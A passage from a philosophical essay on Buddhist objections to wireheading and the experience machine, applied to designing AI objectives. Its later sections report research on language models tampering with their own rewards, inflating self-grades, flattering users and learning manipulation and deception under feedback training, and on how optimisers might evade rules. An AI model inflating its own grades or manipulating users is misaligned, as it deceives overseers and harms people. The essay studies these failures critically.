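The first premise comes from the philosopher Vasubandhu, who observed that when someone breaks a pitcher, or takes it apart in thought, what is left is no longer a pitcher. Feeling has no parts, so it passes his test.

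Hidalgo supports the second premise with an argument about truth. Buddhists distinguish ultimate truths, which refer only to dharmas, from conventional truths, which refer to things like cars. On his account, a statement is conventionally true if accepting it reliably leads to successful practice, and a practice is successful only if it promotes well-being. "My car's engine light is on" is conventionally true because accepting it leads the driver to get the car fixed, which makes the driver better off. So we need to know what well-being is before we can say what is conventionally true. A theory of well-being would be circular if it were only conventionally true, so it has to be an ultimate truth.

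This excludes most of what philosophers have thought good. Friendship requires persons, who are composite. Knowledge and virtue are complicated dispositions, and a satisfied desire consists of a subject, an attitude and the thing wanted. To support the fourth premise, Hidalgo goes through the simple mental events that remain, such as attention, perception and volition, and finds that only pleasant feeling is good in itself. If someone implanted a device that removed all your pleasure but let you carry on with your projects and look after your children, nearly everyone would agree that you had lost something important.

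Hidalgo then answers Nozick by arguing that the wishes to do things and to be a kind or witty person presuppose an enduring "I" who acts and has qualities. No such "I" exists, he argues, so nobody can satisfy these wishes inside the machine or outside it, just as nobody can satisfy a wish for the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees. The wishes therefore give us no reason to stay out. He also thinks we don't have much contact with reality outside the machine, where we believe in furniture, buildings and people that don't ultimately exist. Buddhists think we can discover the truth by looking inward and reasoning, but Hidalgo points out that we could do both in the machine.

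If he is right, this kind of Buddhist can object to good feeling from an electrode only because of its effects. A device that caused no craving would then be better than ordinary life.

### The weak premises

The argument for the second premise depends on one account of conventional truth, and Hidalgo acknowledges in a note that Buddhists have offered several others. Even his own account needn't be circular. We can call a practice successful when people achieve what they set out to do, as when the driver wanted the car fixed and the mechanic fixed it. We can recognise this without a theory of well-being, so the account doesn't have to start from an ultimate truth about well-being.

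His account also has a strange consequence for his own example of a woman in the tank who believes that she is writing a great novel. The belief makes her happy, and the machine ensures that acting on it always goes well. If a statement is conventionally true when accepting it promotes well-being, and well-being is pleasure, then it seems conventionally true that she is writing a novel. But Buddhists use the idea of conventional truth partly to distinguish everyday facts from mistakes, and her belief is clearly a mistake. To count it as one, he needs to appeal to something besides pleasure, perhaps to what actually causes her experiences.

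The second premise also threatens hedonism. Welfare is what is good *for someone*, and on this view no one ultimately exists. Hidalgo could reply that each pleasant moment is simply good, and that "good for her" is convenient shorthand for which series of moments it belongs to. But he also says that a person's well-being is the sum of the pleasures in her life, and a life is a whole just as a pitcher is. If we may group pleasures into a life by convention, it isn't clear why we may not also group moments of affection into a friendship.

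Hidalgo concedes that he has no "watertight" argument for the fourth premise. The Abhidharma lists of mental events include non-delusion and compassion, which pass his test for existing as well as pleasure does. He replies that when Buddhists call these events wholesome, they may mean only that the events are useful. His example is fear of wrongdoing, which does seem to be good only because it prevents harm. Non-delusion is a harder case for him. If the evildoer's device left your pleasure alone but removed every moment of understanding you would ever have had, many people would think this terrible for you too. He uses the same kind of evidence for pleasure, so he can't easily dismiss this reaction.

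Naturalized Buddhists who share Siderits's physicalism have a further reason to doubt the argument. They should reject its second premise, because on his view feelings don't ultimately exist either, and the premise would then imply that nothing is good in itself.

The reply to Nozick proves less than Hidalgo thinks. Someone who wants to be remembered as a great novelist may well be thinking of a lasting "I", but someone who wants her friend's pain to stop need not be. We can describe what she wants entirely in terms of events. Outside the tank, her intention leads to words that reduce the pain in another series of events. In the tank, the intention occurs and no one's pain decreases. This difference is real even if neither friend has a self, and it gives her a reason to stay out for as long as she has real friends in pain.

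He is right that insight is possible in the tank, but it may be unlikely. A person who programs thirty years of literary success has chosen few occasions to notice that fame is empty, though she could also program a meditation retreat.

### Several theories, one set of texts

Harris thinks Buddhist texts are compatible with all three of the usual kinds of welfare theory and don't imply hedonism or any other single theory. They fit a mental-state theory if the states that count are those of a mind free from craving. They fit an informed-desire theory if the desires that count are those of someone who understands how unsatisfactory worldly pursuits are. And they fit an objective-list theory if the list consists mainly of Buddhist virtues.

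The texts don't settle which of these theories is right because their writers didn't clearly distinguish what is good in itself from what is good for its effects. Framarin and Harris compare these writers to doctors. A hedonist and a preference theorist treating the same patient will both want to relieve her pain, and they don't need to discuss whether pain is bad in itself or because she wants it to stop. Harris therefore calls the choice of theory "one more speculative question that is not worth answering".

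For ordinary purposes that may be right, since the theories of welfare all support the same training. But they differ on whether a wirehead without craving is well off. If welfare is a state of mind free from craving, she is doing extremely well. If it is the satisfaction of informed desires, the answer depends on what she wants. Only an objective-list theory can imply that she is badly off however she feels and whatever she wants, and then only if she lacks something on the list.

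Goodman reads Buddhists as valuing both virtue and pleasant states of mind for their own sake. Harris doubts this because a text that constantly praises a virtue may mean only that it leads to the end of suffering. His doubt seems justified as far as the texts go. A naturalized Buddhist could still adopt Goodman's list of goods as a reconstruction, but she would need to give a reason for including virtue, much as she did for making wisdom part of the goal.

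She would also struggle to keep the list short. Harris suggests that Buddhists would leave out usual items such as raising a family, friendship and achievement, partly because these tie people to a life of craving. A well-paid, stressful job may be all the worse for people when it lets them support their children and give to charity, because they are then less likely to leave it. Traditional Buddhists can add that children and poetry bind people to the cycle of rebirth, but without rebirth, that reason for excluding them disappears. A friendship with a little jealousy in it may still be worth having, and once the list includes friendship and children, it looks much like the lists of non-Buddhist philosophers.

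The informed-desire theory has a different problem, which Harris admits in a note. If someone fully understood how frustrating worldly pursuits are and still wanted them, without being mistaken about how things are, the theory implies that she would be better off getting them. Harris adds that Buddhists could deny that such a person exists, because everyone strongly wants to be rid of dissatisfaction and would lose interest in worldly pursuits once they saw what those pursuits involve.

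That is a prediction about people, and it is much less likely to hold for wireheads than for the rich and famous. People are supposed to change their minds when they discover that fame and luxury bring anxiety and loss. The owner of a reliable device that caused no craving would make no such discovery. She could want to be rid of dissatisfaction as strongly as any monk and keep the device for that reason. If she wants it when fully informed, a Buddhist who accepts the informed-desire theory has to agree that it is good for her.

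### Three users

Suppose a woman prefers Nozick's tank and signs up for life, understanding how it works and knowing that she will forget choosing it. The preference reading gives no objection to her choice. Sumner's theory probably gives none either, since she has decided that she doesn't mind the deception. Nozick still objects, because he thinks contact with reality matters whether she wants it or not.

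A Buddhist can object that the tank leaves the woman as prone to craving as before. Nozick's objection is different, since he would want her to stay out even if she were perfectly calm inside. The Buddhist can also object that she is deluded in believing that a lasting self wrote her novel, whereas Nozick objects that she hasn't really written one. Real novelists usually believe in a lasting self too, so this Buddhist objection gives her no more reason to avoid the tank than to avoid writing novels. If other people need her help, compassion is a further reason to stay out, which Nozick deliberately excluded by giving everyone else a tank. The claim that wisdom and kindness are part of a good life also applies to her. On this point the Buddhist and Nozick nearly agree, since he too cares about what sort of person she is.

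The second user has no false beliefs. She has an electrode instead of a tank, knows exactly what it does, and doesn't think of the bliss as belonging to a lasting self. We can also give her the improved device, which causes no craving. The Buddhist arguments from craving and delusion then don't apply, and neither does Nozick's complaint about losing contact with reality. If she lies in bed all day, both he and the Buddhist can still object that she does nothing, and the Buddhist can add that she helps nobody. These objections don't apply if she goes to work and treats people kindly.

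Nozick also objects, at the end of the 1989 version, that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". The woman's happiness isn't a response to her life, because she would feel the same if all her friends died. Many people would find this the most disturbing thing about her. But a Buddhist can't simply take over the objection. When the Buddha sat for seven days in bliss, he wasn't responding to good news, and Buddhists admire an equanimity that bad news doesn't disturb. A Buddhist can ask for a fitting response only where an attitude is about someone, as compassion and joy in other people's happiness are. This requirement again depends on the claim that such attitudes are part of a good life. If the electrode leaves the woman able to feel them, even this narrower objection doesn't apply to her.

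The third user can leave whenever she likes, so she must know that she is using a machine, unlike the person in Nozick's tank. In his 1974 version, people come out every two years to choose their next experiences, but while inside they think that everything is really happening. Nozick thought the machine's pleasures "quite acceptable in limited doses". He complained that people in the tank make no free choices, but the third user makes one each time she decides to stay.

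A Buddhist would want to know whether the third user can stop without distress, and whether she does so when someone needs her. Being able to leave isn't enough, since Portenoy's patient controlled her own dial and still used it compulsively. Suppose a neighbour knocks one evening, and the woman switches off the current, spends the night at the hospital with him and doesn't resent the lost hours. A Buddhist then couldn't object to her evenings on the grounds of craving or neglect of others. If she were unable to get up, a Buddhist would object even to an hour a week, which Nozick might consider a limited dose.

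## Which parts of the objection can guide an AI's objective?

In the cases so far, people chose a device for themselves. If engineers told a capable AI system to make people happy, it might choose one for everybody. A Buddhist objection would help the engineers only if they could turn it into an instruction for the system.

AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean a system tampering with its own reward, which need not involve people at all. In reinforcement learning, a system gets a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more of it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, point out that a system whose reward depends on good summaries can earn more either by writing better summaries or by interfering with whatever measures their quality.

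Tampering provably wins under fairly simple conditions. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most *r* per step on average, where *r* is less than 1, and tampering always earns 1. The system discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, which is below 1, for each step of delay. Tampering for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). One honest step followed by tampering is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). This is lower by at least 1 − *r*, so the system always does better by tampering.

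Africa and Ting then trained two small language models to do a task and grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, the grades for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the reward came from outside, accuracy reached about 0.20. When the model still graded itself but the grade no longer affected the reward, the gap between grade and accuracy on summaries shrank to about 0.55, which still left much of the overconfidence. Africa and Ting also warn that more capable models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether a company releases them.

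Buddhism adds little here, because an engineer who has never heard of craving can see that the summaries are bad. There is also no reason to think that the tampering model is in bliss. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) leaves consciousness aside and defines an agent's happiness as the amount by which things go better than it expected. In the paper's terms, reward corresponds to pleasure, and happiness is the reward plus the discount factor γ times the agent's new estimate of its future rewards, minus its old estimate. An agent that always gets a reward of 1 and has learned to expect it estimates its future rewards at 1/(1 − γ) both before and after each step. Its happiness is 1 + γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ), which is zero.

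The Buddhist objection applies mainly to a system that gives people good feeling in place of a good life. Separating the grader from the reward doesn't prevent this, because an honest outside grader who measured only how people felt would give wireheading full marks. This problem overlaps with tampering with the measurement when people's own reports are what is measured. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, an essay on reshaping experience by controlling brain activity, imagines a controller that earns reward for reducing the distress people report. It might relieve their distress, or it might make them less inclined to report it, which would be tampering with the people who serve as its measuring instrument.

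### When people's approval is the reward

Existing chatbots show a mild form of the problem. Developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people enjoy being told they are right. A flattering answer is a small hedonic shortcut, since it can make the user feel understood without teaching her anything.

Several studies suggest that users prefer flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality than those of a model that didn't flatter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes 500 people who talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. The flattering assistant was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected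 by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. The version they call objective had to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer, this version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the model without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for a version that flattered heavily. Yet its users found it less respectful and less satisfying than users of any other version found theirs.

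Maximising approval would therefore do little to make a system accurate. But the heavily flattering model didn't get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, and people who worked on emails with it wrote final versions about as good as everyone else's. The study doesn't show that more flattery always brings more approval, or that it does much harm in tasks like these.

The training data may also be less to blame than expected. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large datasets of people's comparisons between answers. The preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. What developers tell a model about the user also matters. Across fourteen models, placing a profile of the user just before the question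 increased inappropriate agreement by almost 7 points.

The most worrying evidence is about manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used established training methods to optimise models for user feedback, and the models came to behave much like real chatbots that had encouraged vulnerable people to do very harmful things. The best-known real cases happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. Those platforms may also attract more vulnerable users, so this doesn't prove that the training caused the harm. But it is a good reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that a system has done her good.

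### Three tests

A designer can use an argument against wireheading only if it passes three tests. First, designers must be able to state it without mentioning rebirth or nibbāna, since the people who build and use the system disagree about both. Second, they must be able to check whether the system complies with it. Third, its wording must leave no loophole that would let an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest, wirehead anyway.

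The third test is the hardest to pass. If designers turned the complaint that pleasure ends into a rule against pleasures that stop and leave people worse off, an optimiser could comply by making the supply of pleasure reliable. A rule against deceiving people would exclude Nozick's experience machine, whose users believe their simulated lives are real, and designers could check compliance fairly well by comparing people's beliefs with the facts. But the rule would still allow wireheading if people were told the truth about it. A rule against neglecting those who suffer would also fail, because a system could satisfy it by wireheading everyone.

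A rule against craving looks more promising, because craving is what Buddhists blame for dukkha. An invented example shows how far it gets.

### Ten days of care

Suppose an AI system looks after a group of patients for ten days and has five options. It can provide ordinary care, with the usual mixture of good and bad hours. It can fit the patients with a crude device that produces bliss and craving, a better one that produces only bliss, or a third that leaves them mildly content. Or it can kill them painlessly on the first morning. The patients don't know how any of the devices works and can't switch them off.

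The table shows each patient's daily pleasure, suffering and craving in made-up units, then the ten-day scores under three possible objectives. Suffering here means pain and distress, and craving counts separately.

| Option | Pleasure per day | Suffering per day | Craving per day | Pleasure minus suffering | Minus suffering | Minus suffering and craving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | −20 | −40 |
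| Bliss with craving | 10 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| Bliss without craving | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the objective is pleasure minus suffering, both kinds of bliss score 100 and ordinary care scores 10. The system will fit electrodes, and its objective gives it no reason to prefer the device that causes no craving. If the objective is only to minimise suffering, everything except ordinary care scores zero, so killing the patients meets the objective as well as either kind of bliss does. This is Westerhoff's argument about death, except that here a machine might act on the conclusion.

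Subtracting craving as well puts the crude device last, at −50. This is somewhat useful, because the crude device most resembles what surgeons can already build, and Portenoy's patient shows the harm such a device can do. But the penalty excludes no other alternative to ordinary care. The other three options tie for first place, and ordinary care comes second to last.

The designers might put pleasure back into the objective and give craving a heavier weight, *w*. Over ten days, ordinary care then scores 10 − 20*w* and the crude device scores 100 − 50*w*, so ordinary care scores higher when *w* is greater than 3. But bliss without craving scores 100 at any weight, because there is no craving to penalise. Raising *w* therefore increases how much an optimiser gains by finding a device that avoids the penalty.

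Craving is also hard to check. Designers could count how often patients reach for a switch, but that would measure wanting in Berridge's sense, which the cocaine users he describes had without noticing. Nobody knows how to measure whether a patient clings to her bliss as "mine". So the rule against craving passes the first test, only partly passes the second, and fails the third.

These objectives all depend on how the patients feel, so any device that produces the right feelings will satisfy them. A different rule would require the system to leave people able to understand their situation and change it. Of the five options, only ordinary care meets this requirement. The system could still relieve pain, since most painkillers leave a patient able to ask what she is taking and refuse the next dose. Designers could make the rule a fixed limit and have the system reduce suffering as far as possible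 within it.

We can also use the rule to distinguish two people with the same scores. An experienced meditator might have a pleasure score of 1 and no suffering or craving, like a patient with the calm device. Unlike the patient, she knows what she has done with her mind and can stop doing it.

### Can an optimiser get round this rule?

The rule plainly passes the first test. It does reasonably well on the second, because designers can ask patients what the system is doing to them, compare the answers with the records, and check whether the system stops when a patient tells it to.

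The third test is more difficult. A system could give every patient an accurate leaflet and a working switch, but also a bliss so absorbing that nobody reads the leaflet or touches the switch. Fekete describes studies in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains during short daily sessions. When another group of researchers gave such rats continuous access to both food and current, the rats stopped starving themselves. Their behavior depended on how the experimenters arranged the choice, and an AI system could arrange people's choices too.

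The designers could respond by requiring that people actually use the ability. The system might have to switch the device off at intervals, explain what it has been doing, and let the patient decide while the device is off whether to go on. Withdrawal or a bad mood might bias her decision, so each pause would have to be long enough for these to pass. A patient who chose the device every time would then be much like the woman who can leave her machine whenever she likes, whose case left a Buddhist with few objections. The rule would permit bliss that people keep choosing, but not bliss that a system imposes on them or that they can't escape.

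*Self++* (2026), a framework for AI in extended reality (virtual and augmented reality), draws a similar idea explicitly from Buddhism. Buddhist practice tries to help people see the links between perception, craving and habitual reaction so that they can interrupt them. The framework would likewise let users notice what a system is shaping in their experience, who is behind it and why, and would require their continuing consent. *Self++* claims only a structural resemblance to Buddhist practice. Seeing how an app holds their attention makes it easier for users to put it down, but it doesn't amount to awakening.

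### What justifies the rule?

Under ordinary care, each patient suffers 20 more units over the ten days than she would with a device. Anyone who defends the rule has to explain why the extra suffering is worth it.

One justification for the rule is that it guards against the designers' mistakes. They may have chosen the wrong objective or measured it badly, and patients who understand their situation can help correct this. A contented patient's approval isn't enough, because the system may have caused both the contentment and the approval. As Fekete points out, the patient's contentment is one of the results we have to assess, so it can't also serve as an outside check on them. A hedonist could accept this justification, since a mistake might deprive people of a lot of pleasure. But the justification gets weaker as the system gets more reliable, and it would require keeping only enough people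 alert to notice mistakes, much as a wholly wireheaded world needs only a few caretakers.

The constitutive reading of the Buddhist path supports a stronger justification. If understanding is part of a good life, a patient who loses it is worse off even if the system never makes a mistake. This justification would protect every patient, not just a few. But a committed hedonist denies that understanding is itself part of a good life, and the example gives him no new reason to change his mind.

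Fekete prefers a third justification, that people have authority over their own lives. Even a model that perfectly predicted what someone wanted would not give its maker the right to run her life. Fekete traces this liberal justification to John Stuart Mill, and a Buddhist can accept it if "person" has its everyday meaning. However, it also protects someone who freely decides to spend her life having an electrode stimulate her brain, so it supports the ability to choose rather than any Buddhist view of what to choose.

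The insurance argument is enough for designers today, because nobody can yet measure pleasure, suffering or craving well enough to trust a machine to optimise them. Studies of flattery also show how easily people approve of inaccurate answers. The Buddhist objection makes this worry more exact. Māgaṇḍiya mistook his own good health for nibbāna, and his error is a useful warning to anyone who would treat a user's satisfaction as final proof of success.

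### Buddhist proposals for AI

The most detailed attempt to build Buddhist ideas into AI is a research programme called contemplative AI, described by its proponents in 2025. It has four principles. Mindfulness means a system monitors its own reasoning for harmful subgoals. Emptiness means it treats no goal or belief as fixed. Non-duality means it does not sharply separate its own interests from other people's, and boundless care means it works to relieve all suffering. Its proponents suggest designing these principles into a system's architecture, writing them into a "constitution" that a model uses to criticise and revise its answers, or rewarding the model when its reasoning shows them.

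None of the principles needs rebirth or an unconditioned nibbāna. In a pilot experiment, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 prompts from AILuminate, a collection of harmful requests, with and without instructions to reflect on the principles. Using all four principles together raised the average safety score from 59.4 out of 100 to 74.7, a large difference of about 0.96 standard deviations. Boundless care alone raised it to 71.6 and emptiness alone to 64.7, though the increase for emptiness wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also tested the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They reported an effect on cooperation of more than seven standard deviations.

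These results are less impressive than they look. GPT-4o also marked the answers, and 40 per cent of each mark was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance. A prompt that asks for wisdom and compassion is likely to produce answers that sound wise and compassionate, which the marking scheme rewards. The very large effect in the game is also unsurprising if the prompt tells a model not to treat others as adversaries. More importantly for wireheading, neither experiment offered the model a hedonic shortcut, so we don't know whether it would have taken one.

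The wording of the principles is somewhat concerning. One sample clause makes the relief of suffering the foundational criterion for interpreting all the others. Killing the patients in the ten-day example ties for first place under that objective. The proponents say that a caring system must recognise when suffering is natural and necessary, as it sometimes is in raising a child, and they warn that a model might follow the words of a constitution but miss its purpose. But under another clause, the model would treat every directive as a guideline that depends on context. That might stop it from pursuing one goal fanatically, but it would also loosen a rule that protects people's ability to change their situation.

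Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence that rewarding kindness can make an AI agree when it shouldn't. They picked twenty values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. The effect is modest, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a Buddhist who knows that indifference can be mistaken for equanimity should expect agreement to be mistaken for compassion, especially when an AI is judging the answers.

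Later work hasn't settled whether contemplative prompting helps. In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) built a framework for comparing many models on mental-health tests, partly because new models can make earlier results obsolete almost immediately. The framework runs, but its test of contemplative prompts was still under development.

In *PRISM*, Diamond (2025) proposes a system that considers each question from seven human viewpoints, ranging from concern for survival to a "nondual" outlook, and then tries to reconcile them. Diamond borrows the concept of Pareto optimality, on which an option is optimal if no alternative would satisfy one viewpoint better without satisfying another less. The ideal is "global satisfaction". Diamond reads dukkha as unresolved tension among a mind's reflexes.

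We can apply Pareto optimality to the patients, treating high pleasure, low suffering and low craving as separate aims. Bliss without craving does at least as well as every other option on all three, and better on at least one, so it is the only optimal choice. If we add understanding as a fourth aim, ordinary care also becomes optimal because it does best on understanding. But bliss without craving remains optimal, and the method doesn't choose between the two. In PRISM, the choice would depend on a further step in which the system mediates the remaining conflicts and records how it did so. People could at least read the record and object. Diamond's reading of dukkha gives less protection, because a device that removed a patient's reflexes would also remove any tension among them.

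An older proposal concerns the suffering of machines. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman (2020) start from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that suffering needs a self to which the bad feeling seems to be happening. A conscious machine could avoid suffering by lacking a model of itself, being insensitive to bad feeling, or seeing its own experiences as mere representations, but they think any of these would make it work less well. They prefer a machine that keeps its self-model and its unpleasant experiences but identifies with bare awareness instead of the self. They compare this to Buddhist accounts of liberation and suggest training the machine in a form of meditation.

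The design doesn't depend on rebirth, but it would be very hard to check whether it had worked. Agarwal and Edelman propose giving the machine philosophical texts about consciousness, and a machine that had learned from such texts could describe the selfless state without being in it. The design is also itself a way of engineering calm, since it changes how a mind relates to its bad experiences but not what causes them. That may be kind to a machine that would otherwise suffer for no purpose. A system that did the same to its patients would only stop them from minding poor care. Agarwal and Edelman don't suggest doing this to people.

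Other recent Buddhist writing mostly raises questions for designers. *Compassion at the Frontier*, a report on one of the Mind & Life dialogues, asks whether compassion can be taken out of its context and made a value of an AI system. *Emptiness and Emerging AI* describes a symposium at a London meditation centre where thirty AI researchers, Buddhist teachers and practitioners discussed whether interdependence and emptiness could help make AI safer. Neither question is close to being an instruction that a designer could check an AI against.

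### Whose idea of wisdom?

Many people who would use such a system aren't Buddhists and don't want to become wise in the Buddhist sense. If designers wrote that kind of wisdom into its objective, the system would promote a contested ideal to people who reject it. Buddhists themselves disagree about what the path is for. *ArGen* (2025), which turns principles from the Dharmic traditions of India into machine-readable rules, concedes that the process is reductive and that the result is only one interpretation.

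Fekete gives the general form of this objection. Suppose a regulator allowed people to alter their moods only within an approved range. The regulator would be deciding what sorts of minds citizens may have, even though preferring tranquillity to excitement isn't an illness. Fekete calls imposing an approved mental life "a form of mind control". As chief science officer of a company that makes technology for measuring brain activity, Fekete has a commercial interest in permissive rules, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

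Fekete himself replies that encouraging people is different from compelling them. We can urge others to be brave or considerate without forcing them into a particular temperament. The Buddha, for example, questioned Māgaṇḍiya and argued with him but left him free to disagree. An AI system could explain the Buddhist case against an electrode to anyone who asked. But the distinction is harder to maintain for a system that talks to someone every day, can predict what will persuade her and never gets tired, so designers would have to limit its methods of persuasion as well as its use of force.

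A rule that protects people's ability to understand and change their situation also imposes much less than an ideal of wisdom does. It restricts the system and requires nothing of the patients, who may remain vain, anxious or attached to fame. But the rule isn't neutral, because the system would have to refuse an adult who understood all the facts and asked for bliss she could never switch off.

The designers could allow an exception for informed requests. But a system rewarded for people's happiness would then do best by persuading as many of them as possible to ask, and people might enjoy the persuasion. It would be safer to let someone who asks for permanent bliss have it, but require her to choose it again from time to time with the device off. She would lose only the permanence, which she might reasonably resent, but she could still say so if she turned out to be wrong about what she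 wanted.
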